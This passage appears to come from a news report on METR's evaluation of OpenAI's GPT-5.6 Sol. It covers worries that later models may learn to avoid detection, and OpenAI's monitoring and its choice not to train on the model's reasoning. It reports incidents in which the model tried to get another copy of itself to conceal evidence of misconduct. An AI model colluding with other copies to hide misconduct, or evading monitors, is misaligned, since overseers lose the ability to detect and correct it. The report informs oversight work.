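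METR says it could become more worried if later models appear much better behaved, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It does not think an ordinary test before release can settle whether they have, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI monitors the model's use inside the company. It also avoids training on the model's written reasoning, so the model has less reason to hide its intentions there. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct.
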